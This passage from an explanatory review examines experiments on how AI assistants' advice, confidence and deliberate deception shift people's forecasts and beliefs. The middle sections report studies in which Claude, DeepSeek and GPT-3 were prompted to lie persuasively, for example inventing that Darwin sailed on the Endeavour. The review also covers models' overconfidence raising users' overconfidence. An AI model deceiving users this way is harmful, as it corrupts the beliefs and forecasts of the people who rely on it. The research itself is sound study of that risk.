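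A score of 2.6 here probably means a miss of nearly the whole true value. The median forecast in the noisy group was about 100,000 times that in the superforecasting group, so most people outside the noisy group must have entered figures that were practically zero by comparison. On the same scale, a score of 1.1 means a miss of about 40% of the true value. The noisy assistant's own forecast was off by 57%. Its typical user probably entered a figure from the chat, or one near it, since few people could have guessed that closely.

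### Why did a bad assistant help on average?

The noisy group's lower average error has three plausible explanations. The assistant may have supplied figures of roughly the right size, the conversation may have made people think harder, or people may have used the good advice and ignored the bad.

The published data best support the idea that people benefited from figures of roughly the right size. Even the noisy assistant's worst direct forecast, 471% too high, was less than six times the true value. That is a very poor forecast, but it would still help someone whose own guess was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

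The flights question shows how much it can matter when an assistant keeps users from making extreme errors. The control group's scores averaged 0.39, with a standard deviation of 1. A group in which one person in eight was at the cap of 3 and everyone else was almost exactly right would have nearly the same average and standard deviation. The noisy group's scores averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is too small for even one user to have been at the cap after trimming. These users scored almost perfectly with an assistant whose own forecast was 46% too high. Either they didn't follow it, or the scale is so coarse on this question that a 46% error barely affects the score.

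One problem with this explanation is that the superforecasting assistant also produced figures of the right size, yet its users did no better than the control group on the hash rate. The difference may lie in how the assistants presented their figures. The noisy prompt required a single confident number, which is easier to copy into a box than an estimate with a range. This is a guess, but it could be checked against the chat transcripts.

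Schoenegger and colleagues put more weight on the conversation and the deliberation it may prompt. If extra thought were the main benefit, it should have helped the typical user, but on the five questions other than Bitcoin, the typical user of the noisy assistant did worse than the typical user of the control assistant. The conversation may have helped people think, with bad numbers then undoing the benefit, but in that case deliberation alone wasn't enough to protect people from a biased assistant.

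People may also have used the noisy assistant selectively. Someone who doesn't know what a hash rate is might accept whatever figure appears, while someone who sees a forecast of nearly six times the true number of migrants might dismiss it. The averages on the migrant question fit this fairly well, since the noisy assistant's users had about as much error as the control group, as if they had ignored the advice. But their scores were much less spread out than the control group's (a standard deviation of 0.68 versus 1), so they weren't forecasting just as they would have with the control assistant. Fewer of them were wildly wrong, and presumably more were moderately wrong.

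To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to collect each person's forecast before the chat and compare it with the transcript and the final forecast. If people mainly need a figure of the right size, the gains should come mostly from people whose first forecast was off by a factor of ten or more, and their final forecasts should cluster around the figure in the chat. If the benefit comes from deliberation, forecasts should improve even in conversations that contain no figure. If people use advice selectively, they should move a smaller share of the way toward the assistant's figure when it is further from the truth. The main experiment produced transcripts but did not collect first forecasts, so it can only partly separate these explanations.

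### Experiments that record a first estimate

A first estimate makes it possible to say exactly how much error passes through. If a person gives advice a weight *w*, their final estimate is (1 − *w*) times their first estimate plus *w* times the advice. Subtracting the true value from all three gives

final error = (1 − *w*) × own error + *w* × error in the advice

so the weight of advice is also the share of the adviser's error that the person takes on. At a weight of 0.5, advice that is 100 too high adds 50 to the forecast. The person also discards half of their own error, which is why bad advice can still help someone whose own estimate was worse.

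Liu and Sinchaisri's City Manager Game used invented cases. The best-fitting weights on the assistant's advice were 0.55 to 0.65, or about 0.4 when averaged person by person. These estimates are imprecise because the game had only 69 participants. The 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.79 for advice labelled "enterprise AI" (a city's own decision-support system) and 0.36 to 0.70 for advice labelled "personal AI" (an outside assistant). The data are therefore compatible with anything from about a third to four-fifths of the error passing through, and they give no good reason to think that the label mattered.

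When participants saw advice from both AI sources at once, they put a weight of about 0.35 on their own first estimate, 0.37 on the enterprise AI's and 0.28 on the personal AI's. A second AI source therefore gives little protection against an error that both sources share. If both are 100 too high, the final estimate rises by 65, about as much as with one source. Two commercial assistants trained on much the same text could well share errors.

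To test whether errors in opposite directions cancel, Liu and Sinchaisri deliberately gave people bad advice. In some rounds, they set the enterprise recommendation exactly as far above the true value as the personal AI's was below it, or the reverse. Averaging the two recommendations would have given the true value. With the fitted weights, 0.28 on the personal AI's recommendation and 0.37 on the enterprise one, the two errors nearly cancel in the final estimate, but 0.35 of the person's own error remains.

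Participants missed by 24.9 on average in these rounds, compared with 30.3 in rounds with ordinary advice. The difference of about 5.5 is in the expected direction, but its 95% interval runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5. Participants didn't know that the average of the two recommendations was correct, so it was reasonable for them to keep some of their own judgment. The result shows that an organisation can't reliably remove an outside assistant's error by issuing advice with the opposite error, because it doesn't know how much weight each person will give to each source.

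How much of an assistant's error passes into people's forecasts depends partly on whether they look at its advice. In ten rounds of the game, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code within eight or ten seconds. They saw it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. The codes got longer as the game went on, so people may also have tired of typing them. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw the advice, and three saw it in every round.

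Some people habitually consulted the assistant and others did not. In the two rounds with four-character codes, 29 people saw the advice both times and 28 saw it neither time. If everyone had been equally likely to look, about 18 would have seen it both times and about 17 neither time. An employer who measured the average bias across all staff forecasts could therefore find a small bias and miss a large one among habitual users.

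### Investors and a 5% forecast

Experiments with investors give a similar estimate of how much weight people give to advice when they forecast a real future quantity. In August 2024, finance researchers asked 1,800 American investors what return they expected from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the next twelve months. The average answer was about 8.3%. The researchers then showed everyone the same written forecast of 5% and asked again. Some investors read that the forecast came from analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, some that the analysts had used advanced AI tools, and some that it came from an AI model alone.

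Investors moved just over half of the way from their first answer to the 5% forecast. They moved significantly less when the forecast came from analysts using AI than from analysts alone, and they rated both forecasts that involved AI as less credible. In a smaller follow-up with 600 people, the researchers replaced the unnamed AI with ChatGPT. Investors again moved less than they did for analysts, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

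Distrust of AI would reduce bias transfer if people distrusted worse forecasts more, but here every group saw the same forecast. Another of these experiments suggests that people respond to cues that have little to do with accuracy. Investors moved further toward an AI model's forecast when they read that it used ordinary least squares, a simple, familiar statistical method that tends to predict returns less well than newer ones. Mentioning deep learning had no such effect.

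The 5% forecast was much too low, as the index rose by roughly 15% over the following year. An investor who began at the average of 8.3% and moved halfway to 5% ended up at about 6.6%, so their error grew from about 7 percentage points to more than 8. Nobody could have known this at the time, and the same advice would have helped in a bad year for shares. But about half of the adviser's error passed into forecasts of a real event, even though nobody was trying to mislead the investors.

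### When a biased assistant helps and when it harms

These weights make it possible to work out what the noisy assistant might have done to forecasts of the ruble. Suppose the true rate is 90 rubles to the dollar and people are right on average before they see any advice. The assistant's figure is 153, which is 70% too high. If everyone gives it a weight of 0.55, the average forecast becomes

0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 153 = about 125

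which is 35 rubles too high. People who began with no bias now have an average error of 38%.

Whether they are also less accurate depends on how widely their own guesses were scattered. Write σ for the standard deviation of those guesses and *b* for the assistant's bias. The average squared error is σ² without the assistant and (1 − *w*)²σ² + *w*²*b*² with it. The assistant therefore improves accuracy as long as

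*b* < σ × √((2 − *w*)/*w*)

and at a weight of 0.55 the square root is about 1.6. So an assistant can have a bias one and a half times as large as the scatter in people's own guesses and still make them more accurate.

In the ruble example, *b* is 63, and the break-even point is a standard deviation of about 39 rubles in people's guesses. If people have a fair idea of the exchange rate and the standard deviation is 20 rubles, the assistant raises their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 20 to 36. If they have almost no idea and the standard deviation is 80, the assistant lowers their typical error from 80 to 50. The bias in their forecasts is 35 rubles in both cases.

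This fits the pattern in the main experiment reasonably well. The noisy assistant greatly improved forecasts of the hash rate, where people's own guesses could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but not forecasts of the exchange rate, which they probably knew more about. The calculation also suggests that a biased assistant might well make professional forecasters less accurate. It assumes that everyone gives the advice the same weight however extreme it looks, which is surely too simple. The advice in the City Manager Game always fell between 0 and 1,000, and people may give much less weight to a forecast that is nearly six times too high.

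### Advice without a number

Assistants often give a verdict instead of a number, and people then seem to respond in an all-or-nothing way. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied this with 377 Americans and 160 photographs of faces. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unknown workings of the AI.) For each photograph, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. Participants were classifying photographs rather than forecasting, and the AI was an image model rather than a language model, but the study has 60,252 pairs of answers from before and after advice, far more than any of the forecasting experiments.

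People left their answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases. The average change across all cases was 7 percentage points toward the recommendation, so when people did change their answer, they moved by about 33 points on average. One participant in twelve never changed an answer. An average weight of advice can therefore mislead, because people might move 30% of the way on average without anyone moving by that amount. For an organisation that relies on individual forecasts, a few large errors can be a bigger problem than many small ones.

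Kovach and colleagues also fitted a model in which a recommendation works like a stated probability and people move part of the way toward it. "More likely Over 21" was equivalent to a forecast of 85%, with a weight of 0.30, and "More likely Under 21" was equivalent to a forecast of 14%, with a weight of 0.23. These weights are well below those for numerical advice in the City Manager Game, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the lack of a number.

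People changed their estimates most when they had been sure of the opposite answer. Those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after seeing an "Over 21" recommendation. Those who had put it at 90% or more went from 97.6% to 77.6% after seeing "Under 21". People with less extreme opinions moved by only about 8 points when the advice contradicted them. So a wrong recommendation can make a forecast much less accurate when the person was right and nearly certain. For example, going from 97.6% to 77.6% on something true raises the Brier score from almost 0 to 0.05.

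On the whole, people would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI's advice more. The share of answers on the right side of 50% rose from 61.8% before the advice to 66.2% after it, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. But people didn't seem to resist the advice more when it was wrong. On average, they stopped responding to an "Over 21" recommendation once their own probability was above 62%, whether the AI was right or wrong. They stopped responding to an "Under 21" recommendation once their own probability was below 31% when the AI was right, or 29% when it was wrong. Half of the participants had read how accurate the AI was and how often it got each age group right, and they revised their answers in much the same way as the other half.

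## What happens when the assistant argues for a wrong answer?

The noisy assistant in the main experiment gave poor forecasts when people asked for them, but it had no answer to defend. Later experiments had a language model argue for an assigned wrong answer. In the experiment closest to forecasting, people who answered two-option questions alone were right 70% of the time, compared with 55% for people who chatted with a model arguing for the wrong option. About a third of the questions concerned future events. On those, the model seems to have changed people's answers just as often but harmed their accuracy less, because nobody could be certain which answer was wrong when instructing the model.

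### A quiz with a partner who might be lying

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on 10 February 2025 with 1,242 Americans from Prolific, reported in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The team is mostly different from the one behind the main experiment. In the experiment, 180 people took a ten-question quiz alone, about 350 took it while chatting with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 350 took it while chatting with one of the remaining participants, who served as the human persuaders.

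For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and only the persuader saw the assignment. Most quiz takers therefore saw both honest and deceptive arguments in one sitting. They knew their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The researchers banned web searches and other AI tools.

Everyone earned £5. The 50 most persuasive persuaders earned a £10 bonus each, as did 75 of the most accurate quiz takers. About one persuader in seven received the bonus, so the human persuaders had a modest incentive to try.

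Claude's prompt described the task as a role-playing game to which the other person had agreed. It allowed Claude to lie, and instructed it to always claim to be helping and to write short, casual messages with the occasional typo. In one chat, Claude had to persuade someone that Darwin's ship was not called the Beagle. It said Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task said the ship was called the Terrier, after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

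The quiz drew on three sets of 18 questions, with at least three questions from each set:

- Trivia questions were true-or-false statements, such as the one about the Beagle.
- "Illusion" questions paired a correct answer with an invented one. For example, one asked whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language, and there was no Shiamesh civilisation.
- Forecasting questions asked about events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer than today, whether the S&P 500 would close higher, or whether Mike Johnson would be Speaker of the House.

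The researchers scored the forecasting questions two weeks later, once the answers were known.

### How often people went along

| Who argued, and for which answer | How often people went along | Correct answers | Change from answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 70.2% | |
| Claude, for the right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human, for the right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
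| Claude, for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans both when it argued for the right answer and when it lied, and its lead was larger when it lied. People ended up with Claude's wrong answer 45.7% of the time, but people who answered alone were wrong about 30% of the time, so many of those who agreed with Claude would have chosen the wrong answer anyway.

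Schoenegger and colleagues point out that the quiz also left more room for accuracy to fall than to rise. Claude's honest arguments corrected a net 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while its deceptive arguments made wrong a net 22% of those that would otherwise have been right. By this measure, the honest arguments were more effective, although the deceptive ones produced a larger raw change in accuracy.

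Based on these figures, if an assistant argued this forcefully on every question and was right 55% of the time, people using it would be about as accurate as people working alone. They would be more accurate if it were right more often. But people might well trust a more reliable assistant more, and then each of its wrong answers would do more harm than Claude's did here.

The comparison with the solo group is imperfect because people with a chat partner had to spend at least two minutes on each question, while people working alone could move on after 20 seconds. If extra time helps people remember or reason, the true benefit of honest arguments is smaller than 12 points and the true harm of deceptive ones is larger than 15. The comparison between Claude and the human persuaders isn't affected, because the same time limits applied to both.

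The results also depend somewhat on including the easy questions. When the researchers dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of the solo group answered correctly, the gain from Claude's honest arguments rose to 15.3 points and the loss from its deceptive ones shrank to 10.9 points. Claude's lead over the human persuaders remained clear for deceptive arguments but was no longer statistically significant for honest ones.

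### The questions about the future

Schoenegger and colleagues plot the change in accuracy on the forecasting questions but don't report the numbers. They give averages for the whole quiz and for the quiz without these questions. Each set of questions made up a third of the average quiz, so subtraction gives rough figures for forecasting.

| Who argued, and for which answer | All questions | Trivia and illusion questions | Forecasting questions (estimated) |
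|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, for the right answer | +12 | +14 | +9 |
| Human, for the right answer | +8 | +8 | +7 |
| Claude, for the wrong answer | −15 | −19 | −7 |
| Human, for the wrong answer | −8 | −9 | −5 |

Claude's deceptive arguments seem to have done much less harm on forecasts than on facts, although the estimates could easily be off by several points. Judging by how often people went along with the arguments, they don't seem to be harder to mislead about the future.

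Nobody knew the answers to the forecasting questions, so the researchers told each persuader how the relevant figure had moved over the previous two weeks and counted the answer that fitted this trend as "right" when measuring persuasion. People paired with Claude chose that answer about 78% of the time when Claude was instructed to be honest and about 43% of the time when it was instructed to deceive, a difference of 35 points. On trivia and illusion questions, the difference was 34 points. With human persuaders, it was about 26 points on forecasts and 18 on trivia and illusion questions.

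The arguments seem to have moved people at least as much on forecasts as on questions of fact, but accuracy suffered less because the answer the assistant argued for sometimes turned out to be right. The trend continued on 14 of the 18 questions and reversed on the other four. If a persuader turns a hundred people away from the trend, spread evenly over the questions, about 78 correct answers become wrong and 22 wrong answers become right. The net loss is about 56 correct answers, compared with 100 if these were questions of fact.

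The researchers prompted Claude to treat whichever outcome it thought more likely as the correct one, which could differ from the trend. Because this complicated their measure of persuasion, they repeated the analysis using Claude's own classification of which way each persuader had argued. Overall, people went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 58.7% of the time, close to the original 67.5% and 59.9%.

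### A second model, and a fading advantage

Schoenegger and colleagues then ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company. Of its 559 participants, 374 chatted with the model and 185 answered alone. The researchers replaced the forecasting questions with six questions about finance and twelve about conspiracies. Half of the conspiracies were real, such as tobacco companies hiding evidence that smoking kills, and half were false, such as the moon landings being staged.

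People working alone were right 75.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and fell to 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The 17.5-point drop is similar to the one with Claude, so the harm doesn't seem limited to one company's model.

The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only trivia and illusion questions. When arguing for wrong answers, DeepSeek succeeded 34.7% of the time and the human persuaders 28.2%, a significant difference. When arguing for right answers, they were about equally persuasive. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

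Claude and DeepSeek both became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while human persuaders stayed equally effective. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed a human persuader, and this lead shrank by roughly a point per question. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and shrank by 0.8 points per question.

People went along with Claude less often as the questions went on, and almost all of that decline came from its deceptive arguments for wrong answers. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points between the first question and the last. The decline for right answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

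The researchers suggest that people noticed when Claude was wrong about something they knew, and then gave its later arguments less weight. After a person had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it, the rate of going along with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The equivalent rate for human persuaders barely changed, which is evidence against an explanation that involves no learning. More knowledgeable people will have had more of these experiences and are harder to persuade anyway, but that should have lowered the rate for human persuaders too.

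People may also have grown tired of the models' repetitive style. The researchers used a newer version of Claude to code the chats, and it counted an average of 5.3 repeated phrases or arguments per conversation from Claude, 5.7 from DeepSeek and 3.1 from humans.

### Conviction

The models wrote much more than the human persuaders. Claude averaged 70 words per question, compared with 14 for humans, so it could offer more reasons, real or invented. The models' wording was also more confident. Humans used hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often than the models, while the models more often used emphatic words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally".

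The researchers tested whether style explained Claude's lead using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups comes from an intermediate factor. Maximizers accounted for about 1.5 points, or roughly a fifth, of Claude's lead in how often people went along with the assistant. Hedging made no detectable difference. Length might account for more than maximizers do, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

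The maximizers themselves probably didn't cause this, since Claude's extra use of them amounts to about one word in the roughly 700 it wrote during a quiz. They are probably a sign of a generally emphatic manner, which the count captures only partly. For example, Claude repeatedly used "definitely" in the published example chats, but that word isn't on the list of eight maximizers. The researchers also didn't vary conviction at random, so persuaders who used these words may have differed in other ways that made them persuasive. A better test would give people the same arguments in hesitant and emphatic versions.

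The human persuaders were ordinary participants, and skilled ones might have done better than Claude. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* describes four later experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than experts did. This held even when the experts chose the issue, researched it beforehand and could win £1,000. Those experiments were not about forecasting, but they make it unlikely that Claude won only because its opponents were amateurs.

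### False explanations for news headlines

A two-option quiz records which answer people chose but not how far their belief moved. An earlier experiment measured belief on a five-point scale, though none of its questions were about the future. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans rate 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, people saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong in half of the cases, and could revise their answer.

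About half of the participants saw news headlines, and the rest saw trivia statements. Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and others also saw an explanation about a sentence long. GPT-3, an early language model, had written the explanations in advance, and the researchers had checked their facts and logic and kept the most relevant ones. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported the headline with details of a national bus tour stopping in Raleigh and other cities.

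Among people who saw only verdicts, a deceptive verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Judging by the regression that Danry and colleagues describe, these figures compare deceptive verdicts with honest ones, so they overstate how much a deceptive verdict changes the beliefs of someone who would otherwise see no verdict. The figures for true headlines may also be interaction terms, which have to be added to the figures for false headlines. If so, a deceptive verdict lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.0 point and an explanation lowered it by about 0.4 more, which would be more in line with the rest of the results.

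Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive and suggest that novelty and emotion may be the reason. A simpler possibility is that deceptive explanations had more room to change the ratings. If someone rates a true headline at 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only 1 point, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3. People could give both explanations the same weight and still change their ratings more after the deceptive one. An analysis using the weight of advice would have distinguished between the two possibilities.

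Deceptive explanations were less effective when their logic was invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. These explanations produced 0.35 points less belief in false headlines than those with valid logic. (One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the coefficient is negative and the heading above the sentence describes a decrease.) Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) also call the illogical explanations less credible in the conference version of the study, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*.

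People who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were not significantly less misled by deceptive verdicts, with or without explanations. People who said they knew more about a headline's subject believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation came with them. Because they rated their own knowledge, this may reflect overconfidence more than expertise.

The trivia results deserve less trust than the results for news headlines, because at least one trivia item is mislabeled. In the paper's table of examples, Danry and colleagues list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange.

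### From a quiz to a forecast

Each persuader in the quiz had a specific answer to argue for, unlike an ordinary assistant. The results are more relevant to an assistant whose owner gains from a particular forecast, such as a seller who wants buyers to expect higher prices. The owner doesn't need to know what will happen to try to move forecasts in that direction.

The two-option format makes it hard to say how large the effect on a probability forecast would be. Someone who drops from 55% to 45% on an event that happens has switched answers, but their Brier score worsens only from 0.20 to 0.30. A drop from 95% to 55% leaves the answer unchanged but worsens the score more, from almost zero to 0.20. Quiz takers rated their confidence from 0 to 100 on every question, so it should be possible to calculate something close to a Brier score for the 18 forecasting questions. Schoenegger and colleagues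 preregistered only two outcomes, whether people were right and whether they went along with the persuader.

Forecasters can usually check other sources, but the quiz takers were not allowed to. A quick search would have helped them a great deal on these questions by showing the recent trends, most of which continued. Checking is less useful when the assistant misleads by selecting which true facts to present, because a search will confirm each one.

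The quiz takers also got a warning that most users of an assistant don't get, and about half of the arguments they saw were deceptive. People have less reason to doubt an assistant that is nearly always honest, so the quiz may understate the harm from an occasional lie.

The models' influence may not fade in the same way when people make forecasts. Someone who knows that Darwin sailed on the Beagle can spot a false answer about it within seconds and doubt the model's next answer. With a forecast that share prices will fall over the next two weeks, they can check the reasons but must wait two weeks to check the forecast itself, and even an honest forecast will often be wrong.

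## Does a confident assistant make people overconfident?

A confident assistant does make people overconfident in quizzes. When people saw a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question, their accuracy rose by 6 points and their confidence by 11. When they also saw how confident the model was, the increases were 7.5 and 16 points. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. The main experiment never asked participants how sure they were of their six forecasts, so the claim that the same thing happens with future events is mostly an inference.

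### What overconfidence costs

As explained earlier, a forecaster who gives a probability *f* to an event with a true chance *p* has an expected Brier score of

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part of the expected score is the penalty for missing the true chance. The second part depends only on how uncertain the event is, so no forecast can reduce it. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and a forecast of 90% has one of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25.

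A forecaster who says 50% also has an expected score of 0.25, so raising 70% to 90% cancels the entire benefit of knowing that the event was likely. The penalty of 0.04 is larger than the 0.025 gap between superforecasters and the general public mentioned earlier. Small amounts of overconfidence do much less harm because the score squares the error. Being 4 points too high adds less than 0.002.

### How overconfident were the models?

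Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested five models on 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Their software generated the questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a large public database, using rules of logic. For example, if someone is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, that person is in Japan. The models were therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers. Each model answered each question, then estimated the probability, in percent, that its answer was correct. The researchers measured overconfidence as the average estimate minus the share of correct answers.

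The researchers also gave 2,000 of these questions to people on Prolific, who answered ten each. The table compares everyone on those 2,000 questions. The Brier scores in the last column can be calculated from the published averages and standard deviations of the gap.

| | Correct | Average confidence | Gap (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 | 62% | 95% | 33 | 0.35 |
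| Llama 3.1 | 62% | 85% | 24 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 | 0.27 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 | 0.17 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o was right slightly more often than people, but its Brier score was worse because it was so overconfident. Four of the five models did worse than someone who answers 50% to every question. Stated confidence was almost useless for choosing between models, since the worst and best models both averaged about 95% confidence.

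A single model's stated confidence contains some information. According to the lines that Sun and colleagues fitted to the full set of questions, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time when it stated 100% confidence, but only about 54% of the time when it stated 90%. A user would have to know that "90% sure" from this model means little better than a coin toss. People who claimed to be certain were also overconfident, and were right 81% of the time. When people said 50%, they were right 54% of the time, so their confidence was more accurate when it was lower.

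The questions may exaggerate the problem. The method for generating them came from a tool for finding factual errors in language models, and GPT-3.5's 35% is well below the 50% that guessing would give on yes-or-no questions. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current models.

### What people did with the answers

In a second experiment, 1,364 people answered ten of the same questions, stated their confidence, and could then revise both. One group received no new information before revising. Another saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, with the model chosen at random for each question. A third group saw the model's answer and its stated confidence.

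A bonus rule gave people a reason to report their confidence honestly. The software drew a random percentage. If it was below the person's stated confidence, they won the bonus only if their answer was correct. Otherwise, they won it with a probability equal to the random percentage. Someone who was 70% confident but claimed 90% would be worse off if the software drew 80%, because their bonus would depend on their answer, when an honest report would have given them an 80% chance of winning.

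| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% | 6.1 | 14.6 |

Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, more than doubled in both groups that saw a model's answer. Compared with the group that got no new information, it rose by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence made people significantly more overconfident than showing the answer alone (*p* = 0.011) but not significantly more accurate (*p* = 0.21).

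If people had revised their answers but kept their initial confidence, that confidence would have nearly matched their accuracy. Those who saw only the model's answer began with 66.7% confidence, and 69.0% of their final answers were correct. For those who also saw the model's confidence, the figures were 68.5% and 69.9%.

Their forecasts probably still improved overall. If everyone in a group had stated the group's average confidence on every question, the expected Brier score would have fallen from 0.234 to 0.221 when people saw only the model's answer, and from 0.238 to 0.232 when they also saw its confidence. This calculation is rough because people's confidence varied from question to question. It suggests that the gain in accuracy outweighed the added overconfidence, but that displaying the model's confidence removed much of the benefit.

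The Brier score may understate how much overconfidence harms people who act on it. In a model by Sun and colleagues, people invest more when they think success is more likely, so overconfident people invest too much. The resulting loss can outweigh the benefit of being right more often.

How overconfident people were at the start depends on whom the researchers counted. They analysed 1,161 people and dropped those who had often stated confidence below 50%, which makes little sense on a yes-or-no question because the other answer would then be the better choice. (They describe this rule backwards for the second experiment, but the published averages fit only this reading.) With everyone included, people were about 63% accurate and 64% confident before seeing any advice, so they were barely overconfident.

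### Which answers caused the overconfidence?

People's overconfidence rose mainly when the model was less sure of its answer. When the model's stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, seeing the answer alone didn't make people more accurate, but it raised their overconfidence by about 13 points. When the model's confidence was above 90%, people's accuracy rose by about 10 points and their overconfidence hardly changed.

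On weak answers, the overconfidence of people who saw the model's confidence rose by 16 points, and they did no better than people who saw only the answer and had no way to know it was weak. A stated confidence of 85% sounds high to anyone who doesn't know how often the model is right at that level. In this experiment, the models were right only about half the time when their confidence was 90% or less.

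People who were already fairly sure barely changed, but on questions where people began with below-median confidence, the model's answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0. When the model's confidence was shown, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1.

Results were worst when the person and the model were both relatively unsure, which happened in about a fifth of cases. The published effects for these cases add up to a drop of 3 or 4 points in people's accuracy and a rise of 19 points in their overconfidence, or 23 points when people saw the model's confidence.

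Such cases could be more common in forecasting. In the quiz, people and models were mostly unsure about different questions (their confidence levels had a correlation of only 0.08). A person might know little Roman history, for example, while the model was trained on plenty of text about it. But many questions about the future are hard for everyone, because the outcome depends on things that haven't happened yet. Sun and colleagues note that if people and models were unsure about the same questions, the models would help less and make people more overconfident.

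### Confidence after the assistant is gone

An assistant doesn't have to be overconfident to have this effect. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a well-calibrated AI, with an average confidence of 80.4% and an accuracy of 80%. The AI was a simple statistical model, not a language model, and it displayed a prediction and a percentage. The task was to judge from details such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The cases came from an existing dataset, so they also had known answers.

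The 270 participants made 40 judgments alone, then 40 with the AI, then another 40 alone. In every round they stated confidence in their own judgment before seeing anything from the AI. Even so, their average confidence moved closer to the AI's during the second stage and remained closer in the third. Their accuracy without the AI's help stayed at about 64%.

This made most people's calibration worse. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its 80% took their confidence further from their accuracy. Before the AI appeared, more accurate people were also slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). By the second stage that correlation had almost disappeared, so a person's confidence was no longer a useful guide to their accuracy. An employer who uses confidence to decide whose forecast to trust would lose some information.

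In one version of the experiment, people could revise their judgment after seeing the AI's. The average distance between their confidence and the AI's was 7.9 points for their first judgments and 3.0 points for their final ones. The closer match in the final judgments is much less worrying than the fact that people also became more confident in judgments they made without the AI. Their final judgments agreed with the AI's 88% of the time, and it is reasonable to be about 80% confident in an AI that is right 80% of the time.

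Li and colleagues argue that the AI didn't simply boost everyone's confidence, because some people who began above 80% became less confident. But unusually high or low scores tend to move toward the middle when measured again, even without an AI. No group went through all three stages without an AI, or with one that displayed a different level of confidence, so the experiment can't fully separate the AI's influence from practice and this drift toward the middle.

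Immediate feedback on whether people were right, which forecasters rarely get, reduced the effect. With it, people's confidence in the final stage was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start, whereas it remained closer among those who got no feedback.

### Does expressing uncertainty help?

If an assistant's confident manner makes people overconfident, more hesitant wording should help. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 Americans, who read a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. Participants rated their confidence in the model, not in themselves, but someone who adopts a model's answer will probably adopt much of that confidence too.

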